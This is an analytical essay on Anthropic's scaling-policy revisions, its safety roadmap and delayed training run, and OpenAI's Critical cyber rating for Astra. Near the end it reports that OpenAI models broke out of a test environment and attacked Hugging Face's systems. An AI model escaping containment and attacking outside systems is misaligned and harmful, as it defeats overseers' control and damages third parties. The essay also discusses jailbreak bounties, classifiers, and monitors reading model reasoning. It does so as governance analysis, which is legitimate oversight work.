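Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that Opus 4 was unable to help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not found that the model could do so. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which removed the easiest argument that the risk was low, but passing those tests is also weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, called this a "zone of ambiguity". Nine months after the launch, it still could not determine whether the risk was high or low, even with the results of a long laboratory trial.

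The ambiguity led to more protection because version 2.0, which applied from October 2024, required Anthropic to add the safeguards unless it could make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The first version had relied on tests chosen in advance. If the policy had required the safeguards only after proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with ASL-2 safeguards and done the same with its successors into 2026.

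Preparations had begun well before the launch. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection:

- access controls that vary with the customer and the use;
- classifiers, which are AI models that check prompts and answers for dangerous content as they appear;
- slower monitoring that analyses conversations afterwards;
- a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

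Karnofsky credits the policy with much of what followed, and says researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because it required resistance to jailbreaks. Once the classifiers were built, engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked and decide which customers could have exemptions. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people reported to different managers and had other work. A published goal, and a senior official responsible for making sure the company met it, gave them a reason to cooperate.

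Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth the effort. Resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics may be less valuable than moderate resistance on many, and he concedes that the researchers might have had better uses for their time. In his view, the push for ASL-3 led Anthropic to build up its security work and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But he worries that it also drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

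Before activating ASL-3, Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought its safeguards met the standard. The report had a less expected benefit as a mild form of change control. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed changes to the classifiers, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Staff could still weaken a safeguard, but they would leave a record of it.

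It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the policy. Other companies have added similar biology classifiers. Anthropic presents this as a sign of its influence, but it could also mean that Anthropic would have built its own classifiers anyway. Karnofsky is describing his employer and a type of policy he helped METR develop in 2023, but his account is more credible than most company histories because he credits the old policy with results while arguing that Anthropic was right to replace it.

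### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of what Anthropic had previously committed to do is now in the second category.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
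| Safeguards not ready at a threshold | No training or release, subject to the exception for rivals' conduct | A promise to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights against state-level attackers | Part of the planned ASL-4 standard | A recommendation to the industry |
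| AI research ability | Two thresholds: the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatic acceleration | One threshold: packing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Affirmative case that risks from misaligned models are under control | Required at the lower research threshold | A "strong argument", recommended to the industry |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons; cyberattacks | Nuclear and radiological covered, cyber under assessment | Left out |

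Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, as Williams and Freund stress. The losses concern future models.

Anthropic's models were, however, close to one of the thresholds it removed. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the lower of the two research thresholds, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Two weeks later, when it was about to find out what the rule would require of it, Anthropic removed the threshold. The practical effect was limited because Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and these reports cover much of the same material as the affirmative case. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for models that would have the opportunity to sabotage important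 work.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case for action, because a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous cannot easily persuade governments or competitors. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards planned for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic said it could have solved the last problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

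In the new policy document, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused and the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

These reasons do not all support the same change. Ambiguity is a good reason to doubt that a threshold will persuade outsiders, but Anthropic had already shown with Opus 4 that it could act on an ambiguous result. On feasibility, the announcement cites a report by RAND, a research institute, that calls its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". The standard Anthropic moved to its recommendations is roughly SL4, one level down, and the remark about SL5 does not show that SL4 is out of reach. Karnofsky does doubt, however, that Anthropic could resist state-backed attackers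 within two years without something like a pause. Competition is the strongest of the three reasons for dropping the promise, though the old exception already partly addressed that problem.

In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The report covers all its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In it, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must say so if a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the comparison with rivals' models, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

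The third replacement is a set of promises that depend on competitors. Two of them include a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the new research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this kind of argument, it will delay until it matches their safety measures.

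Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with worse safeguards. The promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one rival is careless, or if Anthropic lacks information about what its rivals are doing. In May 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards because it was unsure about a model, but under version 3.0 it does not have to wait if it is unsure about its competitors. Karnofsky defends the narrow wording by arguing that companies know little about each other's unreleased models and safeguards, so a broader promise could force a costly pause that nobody thought sensible.

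### Karnofsky's case against unreachable targets

Karnofsky's own argument goes further than the official one. He holds that the old policy had begun to make Anthropic worse at judging risk.

He thinks most of the policy's force came from a shared understanding inside the company that management had publicly committed itself, so anyone who put the goal at risk would meet resistance. People will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a published goal, even if no launch depends on it.

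Karnofsky argues that this works when a goal is both ambitious and achievable. The classifiers met both conditions, but ASL-4 and ASL-5 did not, because people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. He sees no way to build such protection in that time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement never took effect, but they no longer had the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3.

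He also thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do more harm than good. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. Because the company could not prove that its models were dangerous, he expects it would look alarmist and make its next warning less believable. He does not rule out a pause under other circumstances, but he doubts anyone can describe them well enough in advance to promise one.

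If the people assessing the models had found that one had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down. That would have hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, done little good for anyone else. He reports enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says that he felt the pressure. He argues that staff can report honestly that a risk is high if doing so does not automatically trigger a pause.

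Karnofsky's testimony is unusually valuable because it comes from inside the process and a company would normally have reason to keep it quiet. He describes how a company can escape its rule without breaking or changing it, by finding that its model has not crossed the threshold. The simple view of pre-commitment omits this. The option is more tempting when the rule is harder to break or amend, and easier to take when the evidence is ambiguous.

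Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and let assessors with no stake in the launch make the finding that would trigger a pause. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but experimental. A reviewer would need expertise, access to company secrets and no ties to Anthropic, and many people with the expertise have social connections to its staff or might hope for their donations. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such review organisations, for instance by committing to work with them. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

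If a public goal works mainly because people at the company would be ashamed to miss it, withdrawing a famous goal may teach them that they can bear the shame. Karnofsky acknowledges that colleagues have debated whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments, and he treats the question as open.

### What still binds a release

Mowshowitz objects that version 3.0 contains no gate before deployment and almost no meaningful commitments about releases. Anthropic's recommendations rest on a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but the company itself judges whether the argument is strong. He writes that a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough. When he praised OpenAI's framework in 2023, he warned that it depended on people honouring its spirit. He thinks Anthropic's policy now depends almost entirely on trust.

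Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy names no test result that would stop a launch, and for most risks it states no condition that a model must meet before release. Someone still has to approve each release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule separate from its launches. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the analysis does not have to reach any particular conclusion.

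Anthropic makes an exception for chemical and biological weapons, promising to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. Releasing a model without its filters would therefore break the policy if the model could help with such weapons. Even here, Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep that promise.

Their overall verdict is milder than Mowshowitz's. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because a public promise to pause had made it more embarrassing to release a model with inadequate safeguards, and because an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the risk seriously. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They viewed the rewrite more favorably after a closer look, particularly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make the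 company more transparent and help compensate for what it dropped. Losing the promise also worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

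Anthropic could also have published the new reports and left the promise in place until a model reached a higher threshold. Karnofsky considered this and decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for what they could achieve and one for what the old policy required. He also thought that a last-minute change would have looked far worse, and that a model might reach a higher threshold soon. But waiting would have shown the public which model the change was for, an advantage he underrates.

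Some critics conclude, more harshly, that a commitment was never real if its author can drop it before it requires any sacrifice. Mowshowitz says that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and he will keep putting the word "commitment" in quotation marks until Anthropic binds itself to a slower and clearer procedure for changes. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he denies that it can change the policy at will, since he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

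The year that the revision took is a real obstacle, but outsiders could not see it. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 during those months, and both still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No rule guarantees that the next revision will take as long. Under version 3.0, the board must approve a change after consulting the Trust, but Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had to give a fixed period of public notice, other people could count on the friction that Karnofsky describes.

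The charge is too broad for the policy as a whole. When Anthropic could not rule out that the ASL-3 requirement applied, it met the requirement, though a late change to the security footnote made this somewhat easier. The charge is about right for the pause commitment, which lasted only as long as nobody had to carry it out.

The argument was still going on in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the abandoned commitments among reasons to doubt Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly things the company had done for safety, including its aggressive biology filters. Those filters came from the part of the old policy that Anthropic kept.

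### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the research threshold and stated that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic later postponed training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Version 3.2, on 29 April, somewhat strengthened outside scrutiny by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and requiring that the Trust approve the reviewers.

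Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it meant to cover. Because the new threshold requires more capability but less destructive weapons, whether it is harder to cross overall depends on the model, and the log does not show how any existing model would have fared under both versions.

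The research threshold changed again in version 3.4, on 8 July. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace means two years of growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

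Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose that progress without AI slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, since 3 × 3 = 9, but progress would be no faster than before, so the threshold would not be crossed under this half of the test. Anthropic defends the choice on the grounds that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might well stay steady. It also admits that the idea has proved hard to define.

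This threshold determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when Anthropic's promises to delay apply and when an outside review becomes compulsory. Making it harder to cross postpones all three.

Version 3.4 also narrowed Anthropic's promise to show the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. The company now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, saying that a growing company needs to guard some information more closely. In return, it must disclose every redaction in the public version. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which makes the sequence of revisions easier to follow than it was in 2025.

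*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, relayed a November Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy shortly before its stock-market listing. Because the article is a second-hand summary, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic did or which safeguards it added.

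## Anthropic's dated safety goals and its delayed training run

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced when it dropped its promise to pause, is a public list of safety goals, nearly all with target dates. Anthropic keeps the current goals on one page with a numbered log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the original wording to an archive, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

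Anthropic said it would set new goals whenever it achieved old ones. It also said it would "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious if the reason is that it "simply can't execute". This falls short of a firm promise, and it does not cover changes made for other reasons.

### What happened to the goals

The table covers every goal up to 24 November 2026. Anthropic did not record when it added three of the open goals, so they were presumably in the first version, from February 2026.

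| Goal | Date set | Target | Later changes | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | None | None needed | Met: two projects begun, logged 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | No successor goal (5 May) | Other internal processes would drive the work | Met: report finished 29 March |
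| First phase of a prototype high-security research environment | 2 Apr 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September (5 May) | Resources went to the broad security goal | Slipped 138 days, then "broadly" achieved |
| Prototype for tracing a model's outputs to a known set of weights | 2 Apr 2026 | 30 Sept 2026 | Renamed (19 October) | The old name was too narrow | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Two new goals in its place (19 October) | Goal complete | Met, logged 8 July |
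| Internal method for finding jailbreaks | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | None | None needed | Met on 6 October, 87 days early |
| Checks that training follows Claude's Constitution | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | Publication rule reworded (10 July); goal withdrawn (19 October) | Clarification; time to rethink alignment goals | Rescoped, then retired with one part short |
| Broad security improvements | Feb 2026 (inferred) | 1 July 2027 | Data-centre and platform security added (19 October) | Anthropic is building more of its own data centres | Rescoped upwards, open |
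| Automated investigation of attacks | Feb 2026 (inferred) | 1 Jan 2027 | None | None needed | Open |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | Feb 2026 (inferred) | 1 Jan 2027 | None | None needed | Open |
| Proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | None | None needed | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Jan 2027 | None | None needed | Open |

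Of the seven goals Anthropic closed, it met five on or close to their target dates, finished one late and retired one. That is a good record, although two of the five required only a choice of projects and an internal report, and Anthropic had said in February that it was highly confident of meeting both.

### The prototype that slipped

The late goal was part of a project to learn how Anthropic's research would work under extreme security, and how much slower it would be. Staff would simulate, on a very small scale, networks cut off from the outside world, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The deadline applied to the first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

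Ten days before the 15 May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September, explaining that it had shifted the resources to its broad security goal, where it expected a larger safety benefit. The company's own rule permits this, since Anthropic chose a different priority and did not claim to be unable to do the work. However, the rule is easy to satisfy, because a company short of security engineers can describe almost any missed date as a change of priorities. Anthropic's explanation is more believable than most because it came before the deadline and named the goal that would benefit. But that goal is not due until July 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it has benefited.

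In October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the inventory and had gone beyond the first phase by building prototype environments to measure lost productivity. It had not focused on the wider project's physical controls, "in favor of other work". The archive lists the goal as "Completed", and the omission appears only in the update below.

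Anthropic seems to have learned something from the project. In May it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future.

### A test written before the result

Anthropic's clearest success was on its jailbreak goal. The company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks that defeat its classifiers. In February it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants combined, and said it would judge this by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

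Anthropic compared an automated system with the human entries in the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Eight bounty questions, each tested on three generations of classifiers, gave 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

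Anthropic fixed the criterion eight months before it announced the result, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But "more substantial in aggregate" does not specify a comparison, so Anthropic had room to choose one, and it also judged the outcome. The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, since they reuse the same eight questions. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic wanted the method partly to prepare for state-sponsored attackers, who may be much more skilled than bounty hunters. It has promised a fuller account, which would let others check some of this.

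### Goals that ended without a successor

Some of Anthropic's customers have agreements under which it retains none of their data. This protects confidential material but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished its report on the problem three days early and then had six weeks to either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish one, because it was already working on a major data retention project and other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

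Anthropic met this goal as written but did not keep its general promise to set new goals after achieving old ones. The reason it gave also weakens part of the case for the roadmap, which it describes as a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments. The internal processes may work just as well for staff, but they give the public no date to check.

Anthropic also removed the jailbreak goal from the roadmap without directly replacing it. It counted the policy goal as met by its Advanced AI Framework, apparently the one summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and replaced that goal with two new policy goals three months later.

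### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company aimed to have a more systematic way of checking its models against this document by 1 October 2026. Staff would keep the public text current and examine a sample of training data for serious conflicts with it. They would also test the models' behaviour and study their internal workings (interpretability). They would thoroughly challenge Anthropic's own arguments that its models are safe, probably by building deliberately misaligned models and checking whether the usual tests detected them.

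Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. It reported that it had kept the Constitution public and up to date, and that interpretability had contributed to all its recent system cards. It had stopped routinely running the check on training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later rerun found nothing either. This is a reasonable but not conclusive reason to drop the check. It was meant to catch only egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it could have missed subtler problems.

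Anthropic attacked its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended, and did not explain why. Of all the changes in the log, retiring this goal fits worst with the aim of not lowering goals through failure to execute. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but outsiders cannot rule out that it ran out of time or staff. It acknowledged the shortfall in the log, but retiring the goal instead of extending the deadline removed the unfinished work from the roadmap's list of current work, where it would have appeared as late.

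Anthropic kept one part of the goal as a minimum commitment, but it had already loosened that part in July, in a change it called a clarification. The original rule gave Anthropic 90 days after a relevant internal update to publish the new text of the Constitution. Under the revised rule, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic rewrote the Constitution in January and deployed the first such model in June, its deadline would be in April under the old rule and in September under the new one.

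### The goals due in December and January

On 24 November, four goals due within the next eight weeks were still open. Two are policy papers, which Anthropic can complete by publishing something. For the paper on the pace of AI development, due on 15 January, an explanation of why Anthropic decided against a proposal would also count.

The two goals due on 1 January are harder. One is a system that, with little or no human involvement, investigates attacks on Anthropic's products, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of them. The other is a central record of all critical AI development inside the company, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Neither goal comes with a comparison as concrete as the one for jailbreaks, so Anthropic will largely judge for itself whether the records are "comprehensive" and the investigations "effective".

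No release depends on any of these dates. Anthropic forecast in the roadmap that its systems might, as soon as early 2027, automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, and it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. The roadmap does not require Anthropic to delay anything if the capabilities arrive before the goals are met. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks after retiring the alignment goal with part of the work undone, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company.

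### The postponed training run

Anthropic has nevertheless delayed a training run for safety reasons. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", because it had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

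Anthropic postponed the start of a training run, though some news reports called this a pause in training or a delayed release. The gate therefore applies before training begins, when stopping costs the least and the new model has no weights to steal yet.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed the public version of its prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to investors before selling shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic disclosed in the risk section that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic warned that such delays could hold back revenue and leave it behind competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*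 (2026) gives the same reason for the delay. This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, although he also cited better alignment, while the press accounts of the prospectus mention only theft.

The filing shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay by late October, before the original start date, which supports Amodei's account of a planned step. It also implies that much of the delay was still to come when he announced it. A run that starts in January after a delay of exactly six weeks would originally have started no earlier than 20 November, so at most ten days of the delay could have passed by 30 November.

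### Release holds and a 14-day wait

Amodei also disclosed holds on models that Anthropic had already trained. The company had found that its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard more capable models require, so it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve them. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both statements. The new automated system for finding jailbreaks may have helped to expose the weakness in the classifiers, but Amodei did not mention it in that passage.

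These holds are full gates, one before launch and one before internal use. Anthropic's scaling policy did not explicitly require either, so the loss of written release conditions in February did not rule out delays. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted these holds from the policy, and in the passage Amodei does not name the models or give the standard that the classifiers must reach.

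According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had similarly held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer one of every frontier developer. He is concerned that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

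A two-week wait will not slow capability research much. If a lab finished a new frontier model every 100 days, its capability researchers would be without the newest one 14 per cent of the time. They would meanwhile use the previous model, which is probably almost as good, so their work would slow by well under 14 per cent. The rule may be more useful for giving the lab time to discover bad behaviour before the model helps build its successor.

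The exemption will also be hard to apply, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment research but also makes the model more useful. Anthropic decides whether such work qualifies. Tech Trenches adds that nobody has the job of checking the 14 days or publishing which work used the new model.

### What outsiders can check

The same objection applies to the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date before the company moved it, or knows what standard the company has to reach before it starts. Tech Trenches concludes that no one outside the company can audit such a calendar. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be an ordinary gap between projects. Anthropic could have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on post-training. In that case, the computers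 would be busy and the schedule would hardly change, but the company could still call the gap a safety measure.

The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus, because a company that makes a false statement to investors can face legal action. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. Other readers of StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic would gain little from a fake delay and lose a lot of trust if an employee exposed it. These are good reasons to believe that Anthropic postponed the run, but they are weaker evidence of how long it would have waited without the safety concerns, or how much safer the run will be.

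Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with what it calls employee-like access. They may be able to confirm the original plan, the conditions for starting training and the date it begins, without publishing anything that would help a thief. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the access is as complete as Anthropic promised, because companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

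### How much the delay cost

Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

The prospectus gives some idea of how much revenue a delay could cost Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. In an earlier draft, Anthropic told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If a model earns most of its money in its first 26 weeks and rivals release theirs on schedule, Anthropic could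 lose nearly a quarter of that period by launching six weeks late. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since Anthropic might make up time later and customers can keep paying for its older models.

Anthropic also has to pay for the chips and servers it has reserved, at least $417 billion worth since late 2025, whether or not it starts a training run. Leaving them idle would be expensive, but the company can use them to serve customers or improve existing models. The delay also put Anthropic at less of a competitive disadvantage because OpenAI, its main rival, had paused some of its own training in 2026.

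In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus closely and concludes that Anthropic told investors it would not slow frontier development on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators, and played down its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic had already postponed a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and his reading makes that decision look a little more generous. The delay also goes further than the conditional promises in version 3.0.

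Anthropic's share price is not a reliable guide to the cost of the delay. The company listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay. But investors had known about the delay since October, and the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

Taken together, the evidence suggests that Anthropic accepted a real commercial risk, probably a moderate one.

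### A public date and an undisclosed standard

The public can see from the roadmap when Anthropic misses a date, but missing one does not stop a model. Anthropic did delay a training run, but the public learned the planned date only after Anthropic had abandoned it. The roadmap and the delay involve many of the same issues, but Anthropic has not connected them.

The roadmap's broad security goal is to harden Anthropic's systems against attempts to steal its weights or tamper with training by 1 July 2027, about six months after the postponed run may begin. Anthropic must therefore be willing to start the run with some of that work unfinished, but outsiders do not know which parts it considers essential. Anthropic retired its only dated alignment goal a week before the prospectus revealed the delay. That left it without a dated public goal for the alignment improvements it was demanding before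 training its next model.

Anthropic could tie the gate to the roadmap by listing the security and alignment work that must be complete before pretraining begins and logging any change to it. The company already removes sensitive details from the public roadmap and shows the full version to its employees. An embedded evaluator could confirm that the work was done. Such a list would bring back the pressure Karnofsky described under the old policy to conclude that each condition had been met.

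Anthropic faces that pressure even without a list. Amodei has told the public and Anthropic's new shareholders to expect the run in January but has kept the standard private. If the work is late, Anthropic could lower the standard without outsiders seeing it, but everyone would notice an extension.

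## OpenAI's Astra models, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI rated one of its own models Critical under its Preparedness Framework for the first time. The rating was for cyberattack risk in Astra, which OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. Version 2 of the framework required a halt at that level until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards, which it had put off specifying. It had four weeks between the first warning and the launch.

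OpenAI was already tightening its controls because in July other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had also withdrawn its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests did not cover. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

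| Date | What OpenAI did | What version 2 required | Did the safeguard come first? | Treatment of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that lacked new security controls | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI specified Critical-level safeguards | Not for the tests behind the finding; for later work, yes by OpenAI's account | Interpreted: a partial pause |
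| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause; kept its largest run on hold; announced a rewrite | No pause of this kind, unless Astra already counted as Critical | Yes, for the run on hold | Exceeded, with a replacement promised |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Critical-level safeguards specified | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Applied, with a standard OpenAI had just set |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Mostly; one round of testing was still running | Applied, on OpenAI's own judgement |
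| 3 September | Began the rollout with the strongest cyber functions restricted | The same | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Applied, on OpenAI's own judgement |

### A partial pause

The decisive test results came in the first days of August. On the evening of the 6th, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It began to move Astra into isolated test environments with restricted network access, strengthened protection of the weights, and added monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can trigger an interruption. It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet these requirements and let the rest continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it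 had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

The framework used the word "halt", which is stronger than "slow". OpenAI could defend the partial pause in two ways. It could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun, because it had not found that the models reached Critical, only that it could not rule this out. Or it could argue that its list of new controls was the specification the rule required, so the halt ended almost as soon as it started. The second defence fits the text well, since version 2 requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, which can be done quickly. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI made neither argument and did not discuss the duty to halt.

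A complete halt could also have hurt safety work, because staff have to run a model to learn what it can do and test the filters around it. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first. Still, someone who read the rule in 2025 would have expected Astra's development to stop.

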